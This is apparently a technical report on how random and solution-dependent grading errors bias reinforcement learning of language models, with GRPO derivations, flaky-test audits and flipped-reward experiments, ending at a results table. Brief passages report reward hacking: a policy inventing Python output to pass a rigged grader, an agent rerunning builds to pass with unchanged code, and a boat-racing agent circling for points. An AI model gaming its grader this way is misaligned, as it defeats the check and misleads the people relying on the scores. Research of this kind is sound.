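# How unmeasured reward noise biases reinforcement learning toward lucky or fast solutions

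## What reward noise is and how a policy learns from it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. For language models, the grader is often a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests on the model's code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is cheap and needs no human labelling, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the grader is a program with its own failure modes. Some of its mistakes vary from run to run, while others remain unnoticed in a test suite for as long as anyone uses it. Reward noise is the gap between the score a designer intends and the score the grader gives, when that gap varies by chance or researchers model it as if it did.

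### The training loop

The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over all the attempts it might make. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at one task. In a coding task, a rollout can take dozens of steps of reading files, editing and running commands, and ends in a patch. The grader assigns each rollout a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe a typical loop in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They drew bug reports from real Python projects, had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt each one ten times, and gave a reward of 1 when the final patch passed the project's tests, minus a penalty for very long attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts had already raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real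 software issues, from 11% to about 20%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 39%.

The rule behind the update is the policy gradient. For each rollout, find the small change to the model's parameters that would make that rollout more likely, multiply the change by how much better than expected the rollout scored, and average the results. For $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at a task $x$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

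Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives rollout $y_i$. The *advantage* $A_i$ determines whether the update makes the rollout more probable (if positive) or less probable (if negative), and how strongly. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in this loop every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including those in steps that did not affect the outcome.

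Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, takes the group of rollouts as its own standard of comparison. With $r_i$ for the score of rollout $i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Take a group of eight in which two rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing in that round. Practical systems add safeguards. Clipping limits how far one update may change the probability of a token, and a KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model.

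These formulas use only a rollout's score, not its actual quality. Suppose that both passing rollouts in the group of eight are correct, but a brief network problem causes the grader to mark one of them as failed. This wrong verdict lowers the mean to 0.125 and changes all eight updates. The misgraded rollout now has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely, while the other correct rollout's advantage rises to +2.65.

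### True reward, observed reward and two error rates

Write $r^*$ for the *true reward*, the score that the designer intends, and $\tilde r$ for the *observed reward*, the score that the grader gives. With pass-or-fail scores there are only two ways to go wrong, and each has a rate:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that a wrong rollout passes, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that a correct one fails. The signal factor $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ is the share of the true reward difference that remains when errors are random.

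Defining $r^*$ requires deciding what to reward. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer cares about sound reasoning, but not if only the answer matters. The error rates also depend on both the grader and the rollouts it grades. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect for one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model judge wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. Almost all such audits use a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change during training.

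### Three kinds of error

*Run-to-run error* is the variation between grades when the same rollout is graded more than once. For example, a test that waits two seconds for a server to respond can pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Regrading the rollout reveals this error, and averaging several grades reduces it.

*Fixed error* is the same on every run, and the designer does not know it is there. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which describes how the company packaged about 365,000 training tasks, gives a common cause. Many coding tasks take their tests from the original developer's change, and those tests often check details such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. A correct fix with different wording then fails every time. The standard check on a task is to run the original developer's patch through the tests, but this cannot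 catch the error because that patch passes its own tests by definition.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) produced the effect on purpose. They graded patches without network access, using a store of software packages built from the reference solution's requirements. They picked 11 tasks where they thought problems were likely, and the reference patch passed on all of them. Of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted on these tasks, six failed in all three runs and passed again once their own packages were available. Because the tasks were hand-picked, this result doesn't show how common the problem is.

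Fixed errors can also accept wrong solutions. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, accept 15.3% of a model's samples that a larger test suite rejects, according to a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, although inspection found that only about half of those samples were wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a training set of repository tasks, in which two families of language models looked for wrong patches that had passed. The confirmed cases were turned into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. The audit also missed some tasks that reject correct work, including two in a random sample of 79 that it had cleared of this error.

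*Exploitable error* is error that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rigged an arithmetic grader to pass any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. Such exploits are reward hacking, which this report covers only for contrast.

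Much of the literature on noisy graders models fixed error as if it varied from run to run. Egashira and colleagues observe that existing experiments typically flip a correct verdict at random with a set probability, independently for each rollout. Most of the graders these experiments represent make repeatable errors. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" will reject it every time. The shortcut is understandable, since a training loop usually grades each rollout once, and one verdict isn't enough to tell whether an error would repeat. But eight attempts at one task often resemble one another, so a fixed error can affect several of them together, while random errors would fall on them independently. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of the task may account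 for part of it.

Grading errors differ in whether they repeat on regrading and in whether they affect different kinds of solution equally. Egashira and colleagues call noise random if, given whether a rollout is correct, the chance of a grading error depends on nothing else about the task or the rollout. From here on, *random error* means error in that sense, and *solution-dependent error* means error whose rate differs between kinds of solution. An error can be both run-to-run and solution-dependent. For example, when a time limit is applied on a crowded machine, the verdict can change on regrading, but slow programs are wrongly failed far more often than fast ones. Averaging over many gradings would make the verdict steadier but would not remove the bias against slow programs.

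### Where chance enters a real grader

Software engineers call a test *flaky* when it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists several causes: external services, assertions that depend on the time, race conditions (two processes finishing in an unpredictable order) and randomly generated data. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) adds the order in which tests run, the random seed and changing package indexes. Golubev and colleagues ran each test suite 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, which they traced mostly to calls to external services and to floating-point inaccuracies.

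Flaky tests make a coding grader more likely to reject a correct patch than to accept a wrong one, because a patch must pass every required test. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails by accident once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch fails about 2% of the time. A wrong patch is accepted only when every test that would have caught it happens to pass in the same run. This can happen. Ding and colleagues found one officially rejected patch that passed in one run and failed in all the others.

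Machine load affects results by limiting memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports runs of one model on one benchmark under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks when the stated limits were strictly enforced and 0.5% when there were no limits. These percentages are not false negative rates, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Tripling the allowance removed most of the crashes, but the score stayed within the range of noise. Resources beyond that let the model succeed with methods that needed more memory or processor time, and the score with no limits was six points higher than under strict enforcement. On one task, models that began by installing a full data-science toolkit ran out of memory before writing any code, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch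 did not. Anthropic used these scores to evaluate finished models, not to train them.

Networks and software dependencies change over months as well as minutes. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained a model at LinkedIn to repair failed software builds. When they replayed the historical cases, 40% of the fixes that had once worked no longer built, and 1% of the old failures now succeeded without a fix. Freezing dependency versions recovered about a fifth of the lost fixes. Training also taught the model to rerun builds when the infrastructure was unstable. Because an episode ended as soon as a build succeeded, each rerun gave the model another chance to pass with the same code, so a policy can learn to exploit even pure run-to-run error.

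In research tasks, where the agent trains a small model and the reward is that model's accuracy, the reward depends partly on the random seed and the random split of data into training and test sets. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, measuring it on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of examples alone. The noise in a graded score like this one is $\tilde r - r^*$, and the two rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ do not apply.

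Reward noise is error in grading a given patch, which is different from variation between attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and found that the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Most of that variation may not be grading error, because the agent writes a different patch each time.

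### Measured rates

Few publications isolate run-to-run error in a training environment. Most report how many tasks remained after cleaning, a count that doesn't distinguish flaky tests from broken ones.

| Source | Procedure | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Regraded 1,929 stored patch evaluations three times on the same setup | 2 unstable (0.1%) | Run-to-run error only |
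| Ding and colleagues | Regraded the same evaluations in rebuilt software images | 16 majority verdicts changed (0.8%) | Change of environment |
| Prime Intellect | Ran the reference patch on R2E-Gym, with up to ten retries | 56 of 4,578 tasks dropped (1.2%) | Mostly tests sensitive to network or timing |
| Prime Intellect | Same procedure on SWE-Lego | 109 of 4,432 tasks dropped (2.5%) | Flaky and broken tasks together |
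| Prime Intellect | Two reference passes and a no-edit check on Multi-SWE | 2,471 of 4,703 tasks dropped (53%) | Flaky, broken and already-solved tasks |

The 0.1% in the top row is a low figure measured under favourable conditions. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened, and both unstable evaluations belonged to a single task. Cutting the grader from four processors to a quarter of one changed no other verdicts. Anthropic's results differ, but Anthropic applied the resource limit to the whole attempt, whereas Ding and colleagues regraded finished patches. Twenty-three of the stored verdicts also differed from all six new runs. Nine of those came from tests that fetch an outside web page, which the grader could not reach because it had no internet access.

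Whether a test appears flaky also depends on the machine that runs it. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that an earlier large study had labelled flaky and reran them on different hardware, up to 100 times each. Only 62 were flaky again, and 61 of the others passed every run. A task set that one team has certified as stable may therefore be unstable on another team's cluster. This may have happened with TMax, a set of about 14,600 command-line tasks, though the two checks of it may only have differed in strictness. Prime Intellect reports that every TMax environment started and set up without fault, while *Train What You Deploy* (2026) marks 6.9% of them invalid, most because they failed a test of their own starting state.

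Screening still misses some flaky tests. *SWE-Milestone* and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* both filter tests with three reruns, which would expose a test that fails once in fifty runs only about 6% of the time. The 50 trials used by Golubev and colleagues would expose it about 64% of the time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* also applies its filter only to the reference solution, so it misses any race condition that only some other correct solution triggers.

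How the system handles a fault matters as much as how often faults occur. When an environment crashes, the system can score the rollout as zero, which punishes the policy for the machine's failure, or it can drop the rollout. *Train What You Deploy* drops the rollout when the starting state fails its test, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) likewise reports a failed setup as a fault instead of a zero. *LEGO-RL* also describes a grader that applied the reference patch on 2.5% of tasks. Every rollout on such a task should pass, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on experience training production models to suggest a rule of thumb that an environment with a failure rate above 5% needs repair before anyone blames the model, though no experiment supports that threshold.

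### From noise to bias

If reward noise affected all solutions equally and samples were unlimited, it would mostly slow learning down. Noise biases learning in four ways. First, if the error rate differs between kinds of solution, training favours the kind that the grader scores higher, even when both kinds are correct. Second, with only a handful of rollouts per task, a single lucky pass can receive most of the credit in its group, and the policy may shift towards it before further samples correct the mistake. Third, when someone keeps the candidate with the best of many noisy scores, that score tends to overstate the candidate's quality. Fourth, when slow attempts time out or arrive too late for the update, the policy learns mainly from the quick ones.

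## What random grading errors do to the average update

Suppose a grader randomly passes 10% of wrong rollouts and fails 20% of correct ones. Correct rollouts then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so despite the individual errors, correct rollouts still average 0.7 higher. Training can use that gap, and most of the theory of noisy rewards concerns how much of it carries over to the policy's updates.

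### Deriving the signal factor

A correct rollout passes with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$. Since $r^*$ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, a single expression covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Every rollout receives $\rho^+$ on average, whatever its quality. Only the second term depends on correctness, and its size is the signal factor $J$.

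Let $p$ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of the policy's rollouts at a task that are correct. The average observed score at that task is $\mu = \rho^+ + Jp$, and this is what the baseline estimates. Subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r - \mu \mid r^*] = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The constant $\rho^+$ cancels, leaving the error-free advantage, $r^* - p$, multiplied by $J$. On a task with a true pass rate of 50%, correct and wrong rollouts would have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect grader. Under the grader above, they average +0.35 and −0.35.

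The policy gradient weights each rollout's parameter change by this advantage. Because random error depends only on whether the rollout is correct, $J$ factors out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde r-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = J\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r^*-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

When $J$ is positive, the average update at a task points in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader, but its length is multiplied by $J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation.

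The result applies to each task separately, so when El Mansouri and colleagues let the two error rates differ between tasks, the shrinkage differs too. Relative to its error-free update, a task with $J = 0.9$ has three times as much effect on the policy as a task with $J = 0.3$. A task whose tests reject every solution, correct or not, has $J = 0$ and contributes nothing to the average update. So even if errors within each task are random, training puts more weight on the tasks that happen to be easy to grade.

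### The reward confusion matrix

The same quantity appeared in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to language models. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied agents that learn control tasks and Atari games from unreliable rewards. They adapted an idea from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels, and described the errors with a *reward confusion matrix*. Each row stands for a true reward, each column for an observed one, and each entry is the probability of observing the column's reward when the row's reward is the true one. For pass-or-fail scores the matrix is

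$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho^+ & \rho^+ \\ \rho^- & 1-\rho^- \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det C = (1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+\rho^- = J$$

The matrix's determinant is the signal factor. If it is not zero, the matrix has an inverse, and a designer who knows the error rates can convert observed rewards into substitute rewards that equal the true ones on average. The next section covers attempts to do this. If the determinant is zero, both rows are identical, and an observed reward carries no information about the true one. The matrix also extends to rewards with more than two levels, and Wang and colleagues handle continuous rewards by dividing the range into intervals.

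They also show that, for one learning algorithm that uses the substitute rewards, the errors increase the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of at most the order of $1/\det(C)^2$. For pass-or-fail scores that factor is $1/J^2$, which is about 2 for $J = 0.7$, 11 for $J = 0.3$ and 100 for $J = 0.1$. The errors multiply the average difference in score between correct and wrong rollouts by $J$, but they don't shrink the scatter of individual scores to match. Averaging over $n$ scores reduces the scatter only by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so it takes $1/J^2$ times as many scores to make the difference as clear as it was without errors.

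All of this assumes that errors are random, meaning that an error is equally likely in every state the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

### Above, at and below zero

Medical statisticians have used $J$, which they call Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests since 1950. It ranges from −1 for a grader that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect grader. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a model of GRPO around $J$ that follows a policy through all of training.

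They sort the rollouts a policy might produce at one task into a limited number of solution methods, each either correct or wrong, and treat the policy as a set of probabilities over those methods. With one correct method and one wrong one, the true pass rate changes over time according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether the pass rate rises or falls.

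When $J$ is above zero, the pass rate climbs towards 100% from any starting point strictly between 0% and 100%. Rad and colleagues find that noise slows this climb but doesn't change where it ends.

When $J$ is zero, correct and wrong rollouts pass equally often, as they would with a coin toss or a test suite that passes 90% of everything. The average update is then zero, a prediction that the random-reward experiments discussed later seemed to contradict. Individual updates are still not zero, because some rollouts in a finite group pass and others fail. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting random movement to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The movement shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rollouts in a group.

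When $J$ is below zero, wrong rollouts pass more often than correct ones and the pass rate falls towards zero. This would be hard to miss if it happened across all tasks, but it can easily happen on a single task. If the answer key is mistaken, the grader rejects every correct answer, so $\rho^- = 1$ and $J = -\rho^+$. Any wrong answer that matches the key then makes $J$ negative for that task. Under the model, training then pushes the policy towards wrong answers on that task, even if the grader is sound on the rest of the training set. In Rad and colleagues' training runs with artificial noise, the pass rate moved in the predicted direction when $J$ was positive or negative and barely moved when $J$ was zero.

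The model simplifies real training in several ways. It gives each method its own adjustable parameter, so strengthening one has no side effects on the others, but in a real network all behaviour shares the same parameters. It assigns one expected advantage to all correct methods and another to all wrong ones. It also assumes that updates are small and equal their averages. Because this ignores the random variation that extra samples would have to average out, the model predicts a delay of roughly $1/J$, whereas Wang and colleagues' sample count grows with $1/J^2$. Clipping does not affect the leading term when steps are small, and the model has no KL penalty. A policy with a pass rate of exactly zero stays there, because training has no correct rollouts to reinforce.

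In this model, the policy loses variety even with a perfect grader. It samples its most common correct method most often, so that method is reinforced most and eventually displaces the other correct methods. The update rule causes this loss, and a noisy grader with positive $J$ only slows it. A claim that grading errors caused a policy's preference among correct solutions therefore needs evidence that the errors affect those solutions differently.

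### What division by the standard deviation adds

Errors also change the standard deviation by which GRPO divides each advantage. For pass-or-fail scores it depends only on the share that pass. Without errors it is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and with errors $\tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The gap in average advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\ \text{ without errors}, \qquad \frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\ \text{ with them}$$

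The share of the gap that remains is $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that grading errors multiply GRPO's average gradient at a task by exactly this factor. The factor depends on the task's difficulty as well as on the grader.

The grader from the start of this section has $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$. For a task with a true pass rate of 50%, the observed pass rate is 45%. The standard deviation barely changes, and the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.41, so the task keeps 70% of its signal. For a task with a true pass rate of 5%, the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, which leaves only 45% of the signal.

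The hard task loses more because GRPO responds strongly to rare successes by dividing by a small standard deviation, and false positives make successes look less rare. At a 5% pass rate, 50 of 1,000 rollouts are correct. The grader passes 40 of those and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, which raises the observed pass rate to 13.5% and the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.34. This removes most of the extra weight that GRPO would have given to a rare success.

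Which kind of error does the damage depends on the pass rate. All three noisy graders in this table have $J = 0.7$:

| True pass rate | No errors | $\rho^+ = 0.1$, $\rho^- = 0.2$ | $\rho^+ = 0.3$, $\rho^- = 0$ | $\rho^+ = 0$, $\rho^- = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 1.48 | 3.81 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 3.81 | 1.48 |

On hard tasks, false positives are much more costly than false negatives. On easy tasks it is the other way round, since there a few wrongly failed rollouts stand out among many passes. Only at 50% is $J$ a good guide by itself. (These figures use the exact mean and standard deviation. A group of eight rollouts only estimates them, and the consequences of that belong to the section on lucky passes.)

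Rad and colleagues suggest that training at $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. In their model, that would be exact without division by the standard deviation, but the division makes the multiple depend on where training starts and stops. At $J = 0.7$, integrating their equation from a pass rate of 5% to one of 50% gives about 1.2 times as many steps as a perfect grader needs if all the errors are false negatives, 1.7 times for the mixed grader, and 2.1 times if all are false positives. The $1/J$ rule would give 1.4 for all three. From 50% to 95%, the multiple is about 2.1 if all the errors are false negatives and 1.2 if all are false positives.

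This may explain one result better than the paper does. At $J = 0.3$, training with only false positives ended slightly below training with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with the final stage of learning, where their equations predict that the remaining error falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them. But that prediction favours training with only false positives, which did worse. Their policy's pass rate began at about 13% and never exceeded 21%, so it stayed throughout training in the range where false positives should do more harm.

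### Random error under a KL penalty

The claim that random error affects only speed assumes that nothing holds the policy back. Many training runs tie it to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Write $R(y)$ for the average observed score of a rollout $y$. The policy that maximizes average score minus penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

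Rad and colleagues derive the same exponential form for a single update that a KL penalty ties to the current policy. For any two rollouts $a$ and $b$, it gives the odds of one against the other:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{\,(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Under random error, the average scores of a correct and a wrong rollout differ by $J$, so training multiplies the odds of a correct rollout by $e^{J/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model solves a task 5% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2. With a perfect grader, the best policy solves the task 89% of the time. With $J = 0.7$, the best policy solves it 64% of the time, and training longer does not help because that policy is already optimal.

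Random error therefore acts like a heavier penalty. Training with a grader of signal factor $J$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ leads to the same policy as training with a perfect grader and a penalty of weight $\beta/J$. A designer who knew $J$ could compensate by lowering $\beta$, but one who hasn't measured it will see only that the policy stops improving early.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which complicates the formula because $\tilde\sigma$ joins $\beta$ in the exponent and changes as the policy changes. El Mansouri and colleagues show that when $J$ is positive, the policy's pass rate still ends above the reference model's, but strictly below the level it would reach with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues' equations agree once they add a penalty. The pass rate then settles above the reference model's if $J$ is positive, at the same level if $J$ is zero, and below it if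 $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi use the difference between training with and without a penalty to reconcile the theory in which noise only delays learning with experiments in which it lowered final accuracy.

### Two correct solutions with different error rates

Grading errors may not be random. Suppose a coding task has two kinds of correct solution, one fast and one slow, and the grader runs on a crowded machine with a time limit. The grader wrongly fails 1% of the fast solutions and 20% of the slow ones. Both kinds have a true reward of 1, but their average observed rewards are 0.99 for the fast solutions and 0.80 for the slow ones.

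With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the odds formula gives

$$e^{(0.99-0.80)/0.1} = e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$$

If the reference model wrote the two kinds equally often, the best policy under this grader writes the fast kind 87% of the time. Under a perfect grader, it would still write each kind half the time. Without any penalty, the policy with the highest observed score never writes the slow kind.

The remedy for random error makes this problem worse. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 doubles the exponent and raises the factor from 6.7 to about 45. GRPO also increases the factor because it divides by the standard deviation of the observed scores. If every rollout is correct and half are slow, that standard deviation is about 0.31, which raises the exponent from 1.9 to 6.2 and the factor to about 490. The last figure assumes an idealized update that finds the best policy in one step, which no real training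 run does. The tendency is still real, because the standard deviation falls further as slow solutions disappear.

If the two kinds of correct solution are interchangeable, accuracy on this task does not fall. But a slow method may be the only one that generalizes to larger problems, or it may be easier for a person to check. Some wrong solutions may also outscore the slow correct one. If the tests miss a subtle bug 85% of the time, solutions with that bug average 0.85, above the 0.80 of a correct slow solution, and training moves probability from the correct solution to the wrong one. The grader's overall $J$ can still be high while this happens, because $J$ averages over all the policy's rollouts. A positive $J$ guarantees that learning moves in the right direction only when the error rate is the same across all kinds of correct solution and the same across all kinds of wrong solution.

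Monitoring the grader's overall error rate would not reveal the bias either. The false negative rate is 10.5% when fast and slow solutions are equally common, but about 3.5% once 87% of solutions are fast. The grader would appear to have improved threefold during training, even though it had not changed.

### Why more data does not remove the bias

With more rollouts, the measured average reward for slow solutions approaches 0.80, their expected observed reward, rather than their true reward of 1.

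More data strengthens the false preference. With 10 graded solutions of each kind, the expected difference of 0.19 is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance will often hide it and sometimes reverse it. With 1,000 of each, it is nearly 15 standard errors. A small training run might therefore leave the policy's preference between fast and slow code mostly to luck, but a large one will reliably follow the grader's bias.

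Studying the grades alone cannot reveal the bias. Suppose a slow solution passes 80% of the time. It may be correct, with a grader that wrongly fails it in one run out of five, or it may have a real timing bug that breaks it in one run out of five, with a grader that is always right. Both produce the same record of passes and fails. Wang and colleagues face this limit when they estimate the confusion matrix from repeated observations. Their method works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies, because otherwise a clean reward and a corrupted one can look identical.

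### The theory of corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) developed a general theory of this ambiguity in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A *corruption function* turns the true reward into the observed reward, and it can differ between states. For a coding grader, each possible solution can be treated as a state. The paper measures failure by *regret*, how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy would.

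Their first result is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret lower than half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other. The fast and slow solutions are a mild version of the same problem.

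Everitt and colleagues then tightened the assumption, since one this loose might seem to make the result inevitable. They allowed at most two states to be corrupt, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and required that many states have high true reward. They still found cases in which an agent that maximizes observed reward does almost as badly as possible. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.99 for 100 states. The construction swaps the observed rewards of the best and worst states. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones fails in the same way, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

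Wang and colleagues point out that their more hopeful results do not contradict those of Everitt and colleagues. Wang and colleagues assume that errors occur at random with the same probabilities in every state, whereas Everitt and colleagues allow the error to depend on the state, so a corrupt state is corrupt on every visit. The results differ mainly because errors that depend on the state can favour particular behaviour. The number of errors matters much less. Two corrupt states out of 100 can be worse than a grader that misjudges a third of all rollouts at random.

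These are worst cases that require large errors. If every solution's average observed score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true reward, the policy with the best observed score loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward, up to $\varepsilon$ from overrating its own choice and up to $\varepsilon$ from underrating the best alternative. Everitt and colleagues considered a bound on the size of the error but rejected it because it fails in all their examples. In one, a boat-racing agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high score while losing every race. A grader that sometimes times out on slow code is much less extreme. The theory shows that errors of this form can be ruinous and that data alone cannot rule this out, but it doesn't estimate how harmful a typical test suite is.

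In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states. Either one of those states must be known to be reliable, or there must be more than $2q$ of them when at most $q$ are corrupt, so that a majority vote is always right.

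Grading the slow solution again on the same crowded machine only repeats the observation from the same viewpoint. Running it on an idle machine with no time limit provides a different viewpoint, and a single batch of such runs would show that the solution passes. However, the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the observation is made, not on what is observed. For errors caused by load, switching machines satisfies this assumption. If the tests themselves are faulty, the same error will occur on every machine, so the second viewpoint has to be a different set of tests or a person who reads the code.

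## Training experiments with corrupted rewards, and attempts at correction

Researchers usually study how a policy responds to grading errors by deliberately corrupting the verdicts of a grader they trust. A program grades each rollout, reverses the verdict with a chosen probability, and passes the result to the training loop. Researchers can still measure true accuracy with the original grader. In theory, if the errors are random and the signal factor $J$ is positive, they slow learning and, under a KL penalty, lower the final pass rate. Most experiments show effects in the predicted direction, but the measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

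### Reversing verdicts on purpose

Rad and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO for two passes through the data at several values of $J$. With clean rewards, the pass rate rose from about 13% to 20.8%. At $J = 0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, according to a comparison compiled by Gupta and Joshi. Noise at this level therefore removed more than half of the improvement in both cases. False positives reduced the pass rate more, which fits the earlier analysis of hard tasks.

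In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed rewards by question instead of by rollout, so that every wrong answer to an affected question earned the reward and no correct answer did. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that compares each rollout with a learned estimate of the expected score and needs no group of rollouts. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the training questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. At 50% reversed it learned nothing, as theory predicts for $J = 0$. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

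The starting score of 4.82% is suspiciously low. The untrained model may often have answered in a format the grader could not parse. If so, part of the 67-point gain came from learning the format, which a model can do even with a poor reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues report the widest range of losses. They flipped the verdicts of individual rollouts while training five small models with Dr. GRPO on either GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) or MATH (competition problems).

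| Study | Policy and task | Corruption | Clean score (%) | Score with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | $J = 0.3$, mostly false negatives | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | $J = 0.3$, mostly false positives | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions reversed | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | $J = 0.3$ | 52.8 | 52.6 |
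| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | $J = 0.3$ | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | $J = 0.1$ | 74.3 | 48.4 |
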